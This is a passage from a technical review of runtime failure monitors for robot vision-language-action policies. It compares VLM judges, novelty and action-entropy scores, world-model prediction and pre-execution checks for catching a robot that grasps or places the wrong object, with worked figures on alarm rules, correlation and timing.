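Recent general-purpose models may do better on finished attempts. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used 1,117 videos of real robots to test 27 models that score robot progress. One test used 34 failed attempts with wrong objects, wrong destinations, skipped steps or movements that had no effect. GPT-6.1 Sol gave 6% of these failed attempts a final score at least as high as the median score for completed attempts at the same task, compared with 12% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 72% for VLAC-8B, a specialised model. These percentages combine several kinds of failure, so the rates for wrong targets alone could differ.

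### Watching the robot while it acts

I-FailSense, RoboJev and the FailBench detectors evaluate finished attempts. A live monitor also has to distinguish a robot that is going wrong from one that hasn't finished. Halfway through a correct reach for the red cup, RoboJev should give a low probability of success because the robot has not yet lifted the cup. A low score at that point does not justify an alarm. Chen's software can score unfinished attempts, but Chen did not test it as a live monitor.

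*FRAMES* (Periasami, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor designed for live use. It checks each movement of a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot about once per second and labels it "in progress", "success" or "failure". At each check, GPT-5.4-mini receives six images: three camera views from the start of the movement and the same three views now. It also receives the instruction, the conditions for success and failure, and data such as the robot's position and contacts.

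A person controlled the robot so that the monitor could be tested on its own. In the wrong-object test, a red box and a blue box of the same shape stood on a table, and the instruction was to lift the red one. In the wrong-placement test, the red box was supposed to go on a blue pad but sometimes went on a yellow one. Each test had ten failures and ten successes.

| Test | Failures caught | Successes accepted |
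|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Wrong placement | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Failed grasp | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dropped object | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Collision while approaching | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

In the wrong-object test, the monitor didn't receive the objects' names or positions, so it had to identify the lifted box from the images. Guessing would classify all 20 attempts correctly less than one time in a million, so the result shows that the monitor can distinguish the two boxes in this scene.

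Ten out of ten doesn't establish a low error rate. At the 95% confidence level, it is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 69% and a false-alarm rate as high as 31%. If the robot took the wrong box in 5 of 100 grasps, a monitor with those rates would raise about 3 correct alarms and 29 false ones. The attempts were also small variations of one scene with two large, differently coloured boxes, so they provide little evidence about telling similar cups apart in a cluttered kitchen.

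The wrong-placement result is much better than the VLMs' results in Zhou and colleagues' wrong-compartment test. The placement task was probably easier, because the two pads had different colours and the prompt specified what counted as success.

Results on real robots are less encouraging for live monitoring. Liang and colleagues tested whether VLMs notice when a robot loses progress on its task, using two kinds of prompt:

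- **Pairs:** The VLM sees two moments one second apart and decides whether the robot has moved closer to completing the task or further from it.
- **Whole sequence:** The VLM sees frames from the entire video in order and gives each one a completion score from 0 to 100. A falling score counts as a loss of progress. A live monitor could not use this exact method, because the model sees later frames before scoring earlier ones.

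With pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 36% of the losses, and 33% of the losses it reported were real. With whole sequences, it caught 24% of the losses, and 74% of those it reported were real. Claude Opus 5.5 showed the same trade-off.

VLMs noticed dropped objects much more often than wrong destinations. After a robot placed an object at the wrong destination, they reported a loss of progress barely more often than they did in general. Liang and colleagues suggest that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. Smoothly lifting the blue cup could also look like progress, because the second image shows a cup in the gripper and the first doesn't.

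The FRAMES monitor's design may reduce this problem. It compares the current scene with the start of the movement rather than with the previous second, and its prompt lists explicit conditions. No experiment has tested whether these differences explain its better results, and the monitor was evaluated on much simpler scenes.

A live monitor also needs a way to report that it can't see enough. None of the models that Liang and colleagues tested could do this. When the camera showed nothing relevant to the task, most of the models that compared pairs still reported progress. The prompt for general-purpose VLMs contributed to this by requiring them to choose "closer" or "further" even when the images were unclear. If a model could answer "uncertain", as in POT-VLA, the monitor could then check another camera.

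The time per answer varies widely. RoboJev takes a median of 0.26 seconds on one H100 GPU, excluding video loading and decoding, whereas GPT-4.1 needed more than three seconds per check in Xiao and colleagues' comparison. Periasami and colleagues report how often their monitor checks the robot, but not how long each answer takes or how soon after a wrong grasp the alarm comes. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their probe inside the policy ran between 5 and 20,000 times faster than a monitor based on a separate foundation model.

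## What is gained by combining these checks with action monitors?

A combined monitor can catch more kinds of failure than either part alone. The action monitor catches erratic movement, and the task-level monitor catches competent movement that doesn't match the instruction. But adding an action monitor does little to detect wrong targets, and if the robot stops only when both monitors raise an alarm, it can ignore correct alarms from the task-level monitor. The main tests of combined monitors report one detection rate for all failures, so the gain for wrong targets must be inferred from how each monitor behaves.

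### Either alarm or both

The two simplest rules are to stop the robot if either monitor raises an alarm, or only if both do. Suppose each monitor has a false-alarm rate of 5% and their false alarms are independent. The combined false-alarm rate is then 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% under the first rule and 0.05² = 0.25% under the second.

Because failures are usually rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce as many false alarms as correct ones. Suppose a robot runs 1,000 rollouts, with 50 wrong-target failures and 950 successes. A task-level monitor with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5% raises 45 correct alarms and about 48 false ones.

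The table shows the effect of adding a second monitor. The action monitor in this example can't distinguish a mistaken lift of the blue cup from a correct one, so it raises an alarm in 5% of each.

| Monitors | Rule | Wrong targets caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-level monitor alone | – | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Task-level and action monitor | Either | 45.3 | 92.6 | 33% |
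| Task-level and action monitor | Both | 2.3 | 2.4 | 49% |
| Two independent task-level monitors | Either | 49.5 | 92.6 | 35% |
| Two independent task-level monitors | Both | 40.5 | 2.4 | 94% |

If an alarm from either monitor is enough, adding the action monitor nearly doubles the false alarms and catches almost no additional wrong targets. If both monitors must raise an alarm, the action monitor discards 95% of the task-level monitor's alarms at random, including correct ones.

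The action monitor is useful for other failures. Suppose the robot also has 50 execution failures, of which the action monitor catches 80% and the task-level monitor 30%. Of the 100 total failures, the task-level monitor alone catches 60 and the action monitor alone catches about 43. If an alarm from either monitor counts, together they catch 88.

An operator can limit the extra false alarms by calibrating the two scores together, as *OGAM* does with its on-track and completion scores. Each successful rollout contributes the larger of its two normalised deviations to the calibration, so the 5% false-alarm target applies to the pair. This raises the threshold for each score, so each one misses more failures.

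The false-alarm rate also has to be measured over the whole rollout. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate at each of 200 independent checks will raise at least one false alarm in 87% of successful rollouts. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) trained a probe on OpenVLA's hidden states. In failed rollouts, the probe separated the steps just before the failure from other steps with an AUROC of 0.972. But with a threshold at the 95th percentile of step scores, it gave an average of 3.3 warnings per rollout even with unaltered camera images. Some of those rollouts probably failed, so not every warning was false, but an operator would still face several interruptions per task.

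### Sentinel: an alarm from either monitor

Agia and colleagues built Sentinel from STAC, which tests whether successive plans are consistent, and a VLM that monitors the robot's progress. Sentinel raises an alarm if either monitor does. They chose this rule because each monitor is meant to detect a different kind of failure. STAC is for erratic behaviour, and the VLM is for steady behaviour that doesn't advance the task. The rule also lets the two run at different speeds, since neither has to wait for the other.

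The VLM receives about one frame per second from the start of the rollout to the present. Its prompt has three parts:

1. **Role:** The model has to decide whether the robot is still carrying out the task or is failing, for example by acting incorrectly or unsafely.
2. **Task:** The prompt describes the objects and the desired result in detail, and gives the elapsed time and the time limit.
3. **Answer format:** The model writes its own questions about how the robot and objects moved, answers them from the video, compares the elapsed time with the limit, and ends with "ok" or "failure".

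Agia and colleagues found that the model described the video more accurately when it wrote its own questions than when the researchers supplied them. In the Close Box task, GPT-4o classified every successful rollout as a failure when it was given only the latest image instead of the video.

The prompt also instructs the model to answer "failure" only if the robot is unlikely to finish in time. This prevents false alarms when a robot is just slow, but it could delay an alarm about a wrong target. For example, a robot that lifts the blue cup after five seconds may still have time to put it down and take the red one.

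In the Cover Object task, where two robot arms had to cover a box with a cloth, a single prompt raised too many false alarms. The researchers therefore took a majority vote across three prompts: the basic one, one that added a video of a successful rollout, and one that added images of the finished task. With this vote, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 85% of failures with 7% false alarms. Adding the action monitor STAC raised detection to 88% but also raised false alarms to 11%.

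Adding STAC therefore raised the detection rate by three percentage points and the false-alarm rate by four in this task. Overall accuracy fell from 90% for the VLM alone to 88% for the combination. The other tests show larger gains. The table also gives the combined rates expected if the two monitors were independent, calculated from their separate results. Each cell gives the share of failures caught, then the false-alarm rate.

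| Test | STAC | VLM | Both monitors, if independent | Sentinel, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cover Object, mainly steady failures | 12%, 7% | 85%, 7% | 87%, 14% | 88%, 11% |
| Close Box, mainly steady failures | 65%, 3% | 88%, 11% | 96%, 14% | 96%, 14% |
| Close Box, mainly erratic failures | 99%, 6% | 77%, 9% | 100%, 14% | 100%, 13% |
| Push Chair, real robot | 80%, 10% | 90%, 0% | 98%, 10% | 100%, 10% |

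The measured results are close to the calculated ones. This is plausible because the monitors use different information. STAC compares sampled action chunks, and the VLM analyzes the video. But the samples are small, with only 20 rollouts for Push Chair, so moderate dependence between the monitors could go unnoticed.

The choice of VLM made a bigger difference than the combination. On Cover Object, GPT-4o raised false alarms on 95% of successes, and combining it with another monitor so that either could trigger an alarm would have produced at least as many. On Close Box, GPT-4o was the best of the three models tested, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised false alarms on 65% of successes. Agia and colleagues used GPT-4o for Close Box and Push Chair and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Cover Object, but an operator with a new task wouldn't know in advance which to choose. All three models date from 2024, and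 current ones may be less erratic.

### FIPER: an alarm only from both

Römer and colleagues took the opposite approach. FIPER raises an alarm only if the scene looks unfamiliar and the policy's sampled actions are uncertain.

It measures unfamiliarity by random network distillation. Two networks receive the same numerical summary of the current observation, which the policy's own encoder computes. The first network, g, has random weights that never change. The researchers train the second, f, to reproduce the output of g on observations from successful rollouts. The score is the remaining difference,

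s(o) = ‖f(o) − g(o)‖.

The second network, f, learns to match the first, g, only on scenes like those it was trained on. Suppose g outputs (2, 1) for a familiar scene and f outputs (1.9, 1.1). The score is √(0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14. For a new scene, g might output (−1, 3) while f outputs (1, 1), which gives a score of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8. The outputs of g are arbitrary, so f can't predict them for scenes unlike its training data.

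The second score is action-chunk entropy. The policy generates a batch of chunks for the same moment, and FIPER divides the possible positions of the hand into bins. If a fraction pᵢ of the samples falls into bin i, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

With eight samples, the entropy is 0 if they all fall into one bin, 1 if four fall into each of two bins, and 3 if each falls into its own bin. FIPER computes this entropy for each coordinate and each future step in the chunk, then adds the results.

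Entropy is more useful here than variance because a policy may have two good routes, one on each side of an obstacle. The variance is then high because the routes are far apart, but the entropy is only 1 because each sample clearly belongs to one route or the other.

FIPER sums both scores over a short window of recent steps, so one odd image has little effect. Römer and colleagues require both alarms because policies can handle some unfamiliar scenes and samples can briefly disagree in a successful rollout. They compared the two rules on five tasks. The constant threshold has the conformal guarantee, but the time-varying one in the table does not.

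| Rule | Threshold | Failures caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Constant | 59% | 13% | 0.73 |
| Either | Constant | 93% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Both | Time-varying | 91% | 35% | 0.78 |
| Either | Time-varying | 100% | 95% | 0.53 |

With the time-varying threshold, combining action-chunk entropy and scene novelty gave a balanced accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.74 for entropy alone and 0.67 for novelty alone. Römer and colleagues still recommend considering a rule that raises an alarm when either measure crosses its threshold, along with the more cautious constant threshold, where a missed failure could injure someone or damage something expensive.

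FIPER raises an alarm only when the scene looks unfamiliar and the entropy of the sampled actions is high, which makes it a poor fit for detecting wrong targets. If all eight samples reach for the blue cup in the same way, the entropy is 0 and FIPER raises no alarm, even if the scene looks unfamiliar. If four samples reach for each cup, the entropy rises, but FIPER still raises no alarm unless the scene looks unfamiliar.

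The FIPER experiments can't show how often this happens, because each policy had learned a single task and received no instruction. The closest case is the sorting task, in which the robot pushes each of two blocks into the box of the matching colour. Balanced accuracy on that task was 0.66, the lowest of the five, but the figure covers all failures, not just blocks in the wrong box.

### Why unfamiliarity is weak evidence of a wrong target

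A novelty score s(o) that depends only on the observation o is the same whether the user asked for the red cup or the blue one. If the user asked for the red cup and the robot reaches for the blue one, the scene may still look familiar because the robot lifted the blue cup in training. A new tablecloth makes the scene unfamiliar without changing which cup the robot should take. To detect that the robot is reaching for the wrong cup, the score has to depend on the instruction l too, as s(o, l).

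The Close Box experiments showed the first problem, harmless novelty. When Agia and colleagues changed the size of the box, the policy still succeeded in 41% of rollouts, but three detectors that compared the scene with earlier successful rollouts flagged all of these successes.

How well novelty predicts failure also varies widely. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee and Har, 2026) tested π0.5 on 12 altered sets of LIBERO tasks. Random network distillation, which scored the novelty of the policy's last-layer features, had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.97 for predicting failure, depending on the set. Both extremes came from changes to the appearance of objects, so an operator who knew the kind of change still couldn't tell whether to trust the score.

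Novelty detection can work well in a narrow setting. Lee and Har trained a real robot to put a green cup in a box, then gave it a black cup. Random network distillation had an AUROC of 0.948, the best of five methods. They suggest that novelty and failure are more closely correlated when the robot has only one task in a fixed workspace.

When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested FIPER's two scores on π0.5, the novelty score did worse on new tasks, but action-chunk entropy did not. The novelty score's AUROC was 0.874 when its training covered all the tasks and 0.661 on tasks it had not seen, while the AUROC of action-chunk entropy rose from 0.793 to 0.843. A legitimate new task looks unfamiliar by definition, whereas uncertainty about the next movement can mean the same thing in any task.

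The second problem, familiar mistakes, is more serious when the robot acts on the wrong target. When OpenVLA performs a trained task instead of following a new instruction, as it often did in the OGAM study, its movements look familiar. In the wrong-compartment test, RC-NF needed its task label to detect the mistakes reliably once all four placements were familiar.

Lee and Har's own method measures uncertainty in the policy instead of novelty in the scene. It makes four copies of the policy with small random changes to the weights, gives every copy the same starting noise, and measures how much their proposed actions differ. Its average AUROC over the 12 sets was 0.866, compared with 0.736 for random network distillation.

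In one rollout, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it where the plate had stood in training, and the uncertainty score crossed the threshold before the robot released the bowl. Uncertainty can therefore reveal some wrong-destination failures, but not reliably. Across the four task sets with moved objects, the AUROC for all failures combined ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. If the policy has learned a movement so firmly that all the copies repeat it, they will agree on the wrong place.

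### VLA-FAIL: unfamiliar features or inconsistent plans

VLA-FAIL, the monitor by Seligmann and colleagues, raises an alarm if either of its scores is too high. One is the chunk consistency score described earlier. The other measures how far the policy's last-layer features f are from those in its fine-tuning data. If μ is the average of the training features and Σ describes how they vary together, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

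d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ).

With a single feature, this is the square of the number of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a value of 16 gives (6/2)² = 9. If the feature normally varied more, with a standard deviation of 6, the same value would give only 1.

VLA-FAIL computes this distance separately for each step in the action chunk and uses the largest. Flow matching starts from random noise, so the features would vary randomly even if the scene didn't change. The monitor therefore uses the same noise every time.

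The two scores did well on different tasks. Feature distance was often better than consistency when the robot repeated a failed action endlessly or fell back on a default movement that didn't suit the scene. Such a default movement resembles a memorised reach for the wrong place, but Seligmann and colleagues didn't count wrong targets.

Combining the two scores made the monitor more dependable, but usually not better than the better score alone. Across two policies and six real-robot tasks, the combination had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than both of its parts in three of the 12 cases, and it was never worse than both. With π0.5 on a kitchen task, adding feature distance reduced the area from 0.99 to 0.74. An operator who doesn't know which failures to expect may accept that loss to avoid the worst results of either score.

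Feature distance depends on the instruction because the policy's features do, but VLA-FAIL compares those features with the fine-tuning data for all instructions together. If the policy treats a request for the red cup as a request for the blue one, its features may resemble those from ordinary blue-cup rollouts. A separate average for each instruction could help, but the operator would need enough data for each one.

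### When two monitors make the same mistake

The figures for two independent task-level monitors, 40.5 wrong targets caught and 2.4 false alarms, are probably better than real monitors would achieve. Monitors often make mistakes on the same rollouts, because an arm hides the cup from both or the lighting makes a red cup look brown.

If p₁ and p₂ are the two alarm rates and ρ is the correlation between the alarms, the chance that both raise an alarm is

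P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two monitors each have a false-alarm rate of 5% and their correlation is 0.5, the probability that both raise a false alarm is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475 = 2.6%, about ten times the rate for independent monitors. The table gives results for two monitors that each have a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, assuming the same correlation in failures and successes.

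| Correlation | Caught, either | False alarms, either | Caught, both | False alarms, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 9.75% | 81% | 0.25% |
| 0.5 | 94.5% | 7.4% | 85.5% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 90% | 5% | 90% | 5% |

As the correlation increases, the "either" rule catches fewer additional failures and the "both" rule removes fewer false alarms. At a correlation of 1, the second monitor duplicates the first and adds nothing.

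Worse, a monitor can share the policy's mistakes. π0.5 contains PaliGemma, a vision-language model, and I-FailSense, the monitor trained on mismatched videos, uses its successor, PaliGemma 2. If PaliGemma confuses an eggplant with grapes, π0.5 may take the eggplant when told to take the grapes, and I-FailSense may then accept the eggplant as grapes. Nobody has measured how often this pair makes the same mistake. FIPER is linked more closely to the policy because its novelty score uses the policy's own encoder. If that encoder produces nearly the same numbers for two objects, no network can tell them apart from those numbers.

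A monitor's test results can be misleading if it tends to confuse the same objects as the policy. Suppose it catches 95% of wrong targets when the objects are easy to tell apart, but only 40% when both it and the policy tend to confuse them. If 30 of the robot's 50 wrong-target failures involve these confusing objects, the monitor catches 12 of those and 19 of the other 20, for a detection rate of 62%. A test with randomly chosen wrong objects would contain few of the confusing pairs and give a rate closer to 95%.

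A monitor that uses a different vision model from the policy's, another camera or a direct depth measurement is less likely to repeat the policy's error. It may be more useful than a slightly more accurate monitor that shares the policy's vision model.

### Arranging the checks by cost

The slowest check takes more than a million times as much computing time as the fastest. The figures below come from different computers and tasks, so only the large differences are meaningful. The first figure is an estimate based on how few calculations that check needs.

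| Check | Time per check |
|---|---|
| Comparing commands with fixed limits, as in SafeContract | Microseconds |
| Small network that reads the policy's features (SAFE, FIPER's novelty score) | 0.1–0.3 ms |
| Both VLA-FAIL scores | 1–3 ms |
| RC-NF, including object tracking | 87 ms |
| CARE's geometric rules | 0.24 s |
| RoboJev, a small VLM | 0.26 s |
| GPT-4.1 as a judge | 3.4 s |
| GPT-4o watching a video in the Sentinel study | 14 s |

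Monitors that need many sampled chunks are slower than one would expect from their formulas. Bhardwaj and colleagues list 0.4 milliseconds for STAC and 1.1 milliseconds for action-chunk entropy, presumably excluding the time to generate the samples. Seligmann and colleagues generated 32 samples per query for each of these methods and found both too slow to run live on their VLAs. VLA-FAIL, which needs no extra samples, increased π0.5's time per query from 77 to 78 milliseconds.

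An operator could arrange the checks in layers:

1. At every command, the robot checks speed and position limits.
2. At every query to the policy, it checks chunk consistency and the policy's features.
3. Several times per second, a tracker checks which object the gripper is approaching.
4. When the gripper closes or opens, and every few seconds otherwise, a VLM checks the object and destination against the instruction.

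A large VLM is too slow to check every query. In a 30-second rollout with two queries per second, 60 checks at 3.4 seconds each would take 204 seconds. Agia and colleagues ran their VLM only twice per rollout.

The tracker and the VLM need their own schedule or triggers that don't depend on strange movement. The closing of the gripper is a good trigger because it happens whether the robot takes the right cup or the wrong one. Calling the VLM only after an action check has raised an alarm would save money, but it is another form of the "both" rule. If the action check reacts to only 5% of wrong-target failures, the VLM never examines the other 95%, and even a perfect VLM can't catch them.

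### Which combinations researchers have tested

*SentryVLA* (Lyu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also combines actions with internal features, but in a different way from Sentinel, FIPER and VLA-FAIL. It estimates an upper limit on how far each sampled action deviates from expert behaviour and uses this to choose the best of several candidates, which helps to prevent failures. To detect unusual situations, it computes a separate score from the policy's internal state, again a Mahalanobis distance.

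*VLA-Scope* (2026) replaces the "either" and "both" rules with a weighted sum. Its inputs are measurements of the actions so far, a compressed average of the policy's internal features, and the kind of unfamiliar situation that a classifier predicts from the first image and the instruction. If a, h and c stand for these inputs, logistic regression gives the probability of failure as

P(failure) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_a · a + w_h · h + w_c · c + b))).

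When the scores are combined in a weighted sum, two moderately high scores can raise an alarm even if neither would cross its own threshold. Training on successful and failed rollouts sets the weights, so the method can learn to give novelty less weight when it is harmless. This training requires examples of failures, which Sentinel, FIPER and VLA-FAIL do not need. If those examples include few wrong-target failures, the weights will mostly reflect other kinds of failure.

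| Combination | How it combines them | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plan consistency and a VLM (Sentinel) | Either | Tested on policies trained for single tasks |
| Scene novelty and action entropy (FIPER) | Both | Tested on policies trained for single tasks |
| Feature distance and plan consistency (VLA-FAIL) | Either | Tested on two VLAs |
| Action deviation and feature distance (SentryVLA) | Separate uses | Tested on VLAs |
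| Actions, features and kind of situation (VLA-Scope) | Weighted sum | Tested on VLAs |
| VLA-FAIL and a VLM | Not specified | Proposed by Seligmann and colleagues |
| Action monitor and object tracker, or action monitor and OGAM | Either would suit wrong targets | Not tested in these studies |

The "either" rule would suit a combination of VLA-FAIL and a VLM, because VLA-FAIL would often miss cases where the policy confidently ignores its instruction. The layered arrangement above is also untested as a whole. To measure its benefit, researchers would need to collect rollouts with both execution failures and wrong targets, label the two separately, and compare the arrangement with the VLM or tracker alone at the same overall false-alarm rate.

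## Can the alarm come early enough to prevent the mistake?

An alarm can prevent a wrong grasp if the monitor raises it within a fraction of a second and the robot can interrupt a movement it has already started. A monitor that takes several seconds is too slow to prevent the grasp, but it may still stop the robot before the wrong object is put down. A monitor can catch the mistake earliest by checking a planned movement before the robot makes it. The main tests of alarm timing used other kinds of failure or combined all kinds, so they don't show how often alarms prevent wrong-target failures.

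### From choosing a target to letting go

When a robot takes the wrong object, each stage gives a monitor new evidence and makes the mistake harder to undo.

| Stage | New evidence | What the robot can still undo |
|---|---|---|
| Target choice | The policy's attention, hidden states, written plan or proposed action chunk | Everything, by discarding the chunk |
| Approach | The gripper's path relative to each tracked object | Everything, by moving back, unless the arm has bumped into something |
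| Contact | The object between the fingers | The grasp, by opening the gripper, although a light object may have tipped over |
| Lift | The object that moves with the hand | The lift, by returning the object to its recorded position |
| Placement | Where the object ends up | A book in the wrong compartment, but not milk poured into the wrong bowl |

An action monitor may raise an alarm at any stage if the robot moves erratically, but when the robot reaches steadily for the wrong cup, there is no erratic movement to detect. If the robot has the right object but the wrong destination, its actions are correct up to the lift, so the monitor has to detect the mistake while the robot is carrying the object.

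### A time budget

Suppose a user asks for the red cup, but the robot reaches the blue cup after 2 seconds, closes its gripper by 2.5 seconds and releases the cup somewhere else at 6.5 seconds. In the earlier example with two cups about 41 cm away, the path gave 95% confidence in the target after 24 cm. At constant speed, the robot covers that distance in about 1.2 seconds.

| Evidence | Available at | Alarm if the monitor takes 0.1 s | Alarm if the monitor takes 3 s |
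|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed chunk or policy internals | 0 s | 0.1 s | 3.0 s |
| Path of the gripper | 1.2 s | 1.3 s | 4.2 s |
| Object in the closed gripper | 2.5 s | 2.6 s | 5.5 s |

All three of the slow monitor's alarms come too late to prevent the grasp, but before the robot releases the cup. OGAM would also be too late to prevent this grasp because it can't stop a robot in the first five seconds.

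The robot's response takes time too. If each chunk runs for 1 second without new input and the robot can't interrupt it, the alarm at 1.3 seconds can't change the motion until 2 seconds, when the gripper is already at the cup. If the robot can interrupt the chunk and the policy needs 0.3 seconds to produce a new one, the arm changes course at 1.6 seconds, when the gripper is still about 8 cm from the cup.

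The robot could instead wait for the monitor's approval before executing each chunk. With the fast monitor, this adds 0.1 seconds to every second of movement. With the slow one, the task takes four times as long. A compromise is to wait only before the first chunk and before the gripper closes or opens.

Current VLMs illustrate the trade-off between speed and accuracy. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) gave several models 80 yes-or-no questions about whether a robot had made progress towards a subgoal. The cases that should get a "no" included movements involving the wrong object. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next averaged 0.28 seconds per question in the full test and was right about progress 55% of the time. GPT-6 Astra was right 76% of the time but took 8.7 seconds, longer than the whole task in the example.

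### Comparing the camera image with a prediction

A monitor can also predict the next camera image and raise an alarm when the actual image doesn't match. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to monitor the robot during a chunk of actions, when the policy receives no new images. Each chunk contains 50 actions and lasts 5 seconds.

A separate network, called a world model, uses the latest camera image and the actions the robot is about to execute to predict a numerical summary of the next few images. When a new image arrives, the monitor measures how far it differs from the prediction and expresses the result as the number of standard deviations from the average difference in successful rollouts. A single large value may only mean that the arm briefly blocked the camera, so another network combines the last 32 steps into a risk score. Conformal calibration sets the alarm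 threshold.

The researchers tested CheckVLA in 1,080 simulated rollouts in which they pushed the robot or an object, briefly shifted the robot's joints, or moved an object. They counted an alarm as timely if it came after the disturbance began but early enough for a new chunk to rescue the task. They determined that deadline by trying several ways of replacing the chunk.

| Monitor, with a 5% false-alarm target | Timely alarms |
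|---|---|
| CheckVLA | 77.9% |
| Probe on the policy's features, read once per chunk | 68.6% |
| World model without the actions | 48.6% |
| World model trained with mismatched actions | 37.9% |

Knowing the planned actions therefore made a large difference. If the arm is supposed to move left, the monitor should predict how that movement will change the image and raise an alarm only for other changes.

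The robot's success also depended on how quickly it got a replacement chunk. It completed 55.8% of the disturbed rollouts when the replacement was immediate, 47.6% with a delay of 0.3 seconds, which is about how long the policy took, and 31.4% with a delay of 1 second. When the robot ignored the alarm until the chunk ended, it completed 34.0%, so interrupting the chunk no longer helped if the delay was 1 second.

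### Could CheckVLA catch a wrong target?

CheckVLA would probably miss a robot that smoothly takes the wrong cup. Suppose the user asks for the red cup, but the policy commits to a chunk of actions that moves the gripper to the blue cup and closes it. The world model uses these actions to predict an image of the gripper holding the blue cup. The camera then shows the gripper holding the blue cup, so the difference between the predicted and camera images is small.

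The world model doesn't receive the instruction. The network that computes the risk score gets a short summary of stored policy features, which might contain traces of the instruction, but this network isn't trained to compare the robot's target with the instruction.

Liu, Sun and colleagues describe a "confidently wrong" group of rollouts, in which the policy was certain but the world model's risk score was high. In one test, this group made up 25% of the rollouts and contained 48% of the failures. The term refers to a policy that continues confidently after something unexpected happens, such as an object slipping from the gripper. A robot that takes the wrong cup as planned would more likely be in the group with low uncertainty and low risk, which contained another 25% of the failures.

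CheckVLA could help if the scene changes during a chunk. If someone swaps the two cups while the arm is approaching, the image no longer matches the prediction. In the tests with moved objects, 76.2% of the alarms were timely. The policy would then get a new image in time to change course. However, a policy that has memorised where to reach might still go to the old place.

### Predicting failure from the proposed movement

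CheckVLA needs the robot to start moving before it can compare anything. ReAP, which Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) describe in *REAP*, can score a chunk beforehand. It has two parts:

1. A detector estimates from the current camera images how much the scene looks like a failing rollout. It learns from successful and failed rollouts, with a target value that is always 0 in successes and rises from 0 to 1 over the course of each failure.
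2. A predictor takes the detector's summary of the current scene and the proposed actions, and predicts what the summary will be after the robot executes them. The detector then scores this predicted scene.

ReAP raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold. The predictor adds 14 milliseconds to a 67-millisecond policy query, so it easily fits the time budget.

With OpenVLA on LIBERO's long tasks, adding the predictor to the detector reduced the average detection time from 45% to 33% of the rollout, with missed failures counted as 100%. Balanced accuracy also rose, from 0.74 to 0.77. On a real robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.71 for folding cloth, 0.90 for stacking plates and 0.80 for picking cubes.

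These results combine all types of failure. Like CheckVLA, ReAP doesn't receive the instruction, so it can't check the robot's target against it. It may still detect some wrong targets on LIBERO, where the scene often reveals the task, but the scene would not help on a table where both requests are reasonable.

### Checking a movement against the instruction

A check needs both the instruction and the proposed movement to catch a wrong target before the robot moves. In an example from *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), a robot had to find a purple fruit and proposed to pick up a strawberry. A language model that checked the proposal rejected it because a strawberry isn't purple.

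That robot chose from named skills, so its proposal already contained the word "strawberry". A VLA's action chunk contains only numbers, so a monitor has to work out where the gripper would go and what is there. *VeriSpace* (2026) describes a checker that locates the gripper, the object and the destination, then estimates whether the proposed actions would line up with the target and bring the scene closer to the goal.

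Another approach is to estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed if the robot executes the proposed actions U and then continues with its usual policy. *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) defines this as

Q(x, U) = P(success | x, U, usual policy afterwards),

where x includes the current observation. For a wrong-target check, x would also have to contain the instruction. Even then, Q could stay high for a chunk aimed at the wrong cup if the policy often corrects itself later.

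*Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (Zhang and Shah, 2026) uses a check of this kind to choose between movements. Before the robot starts, a VLM names the object to handle, a detector finds it, and the VLM draws a path for the gripper on the camera image. The policy then proposes five chunks at each step. In less than a millisecond, a program projects them onto the image and selects the one closest to the path. The VLM is slow, but it runs only at the start, so it doesn't delay the robot later.

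This raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points in simulation and 35 on real robots. The researchers did not count wrong targets separately. The method also relies on the first path being right. If the VLM draws it to the blue cup, the program selects the chunks that lead there.

The program can only choose from what the policy proposes, a limitation that Zhang and Shah acknowledge. If each proposal has an independent probability p of heading for the right cup, the chance that at least one of five does is

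1 − (1 − p)⁵.

This is 67% for p = 20%, but only 5% for p = 1%. When even the best of the five chunks is far from the path, a monitor could raise an alarm instead of letting the robot execute it.

### Why trying again may repeat the mistake

The simplest response to an alarm is to move the arm back and let the policy try again. This makes sense after a missed grasp, because a slightly different movement may succeed. But after a wrong-target failure, the policy receives the same instruction and nearly the same image as before, so it may well reach for the same object again.

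Suppose the policy takes the wrong cup 1% of the time in 90% of scenes and 95% of the time in the other 10%. Its overall error rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 95% = 10.4%. Because 91% of the errors come from the difficult scenes, a second attempt in the same scene after an error has about an 87% chance of going wrong, not the roughly 10% an operator might expect from the overall rate.

The results for memorised movements suggest this concern is realistic. In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT went to the scene's usual place every time, so random variation between attempts would rarely have helped.

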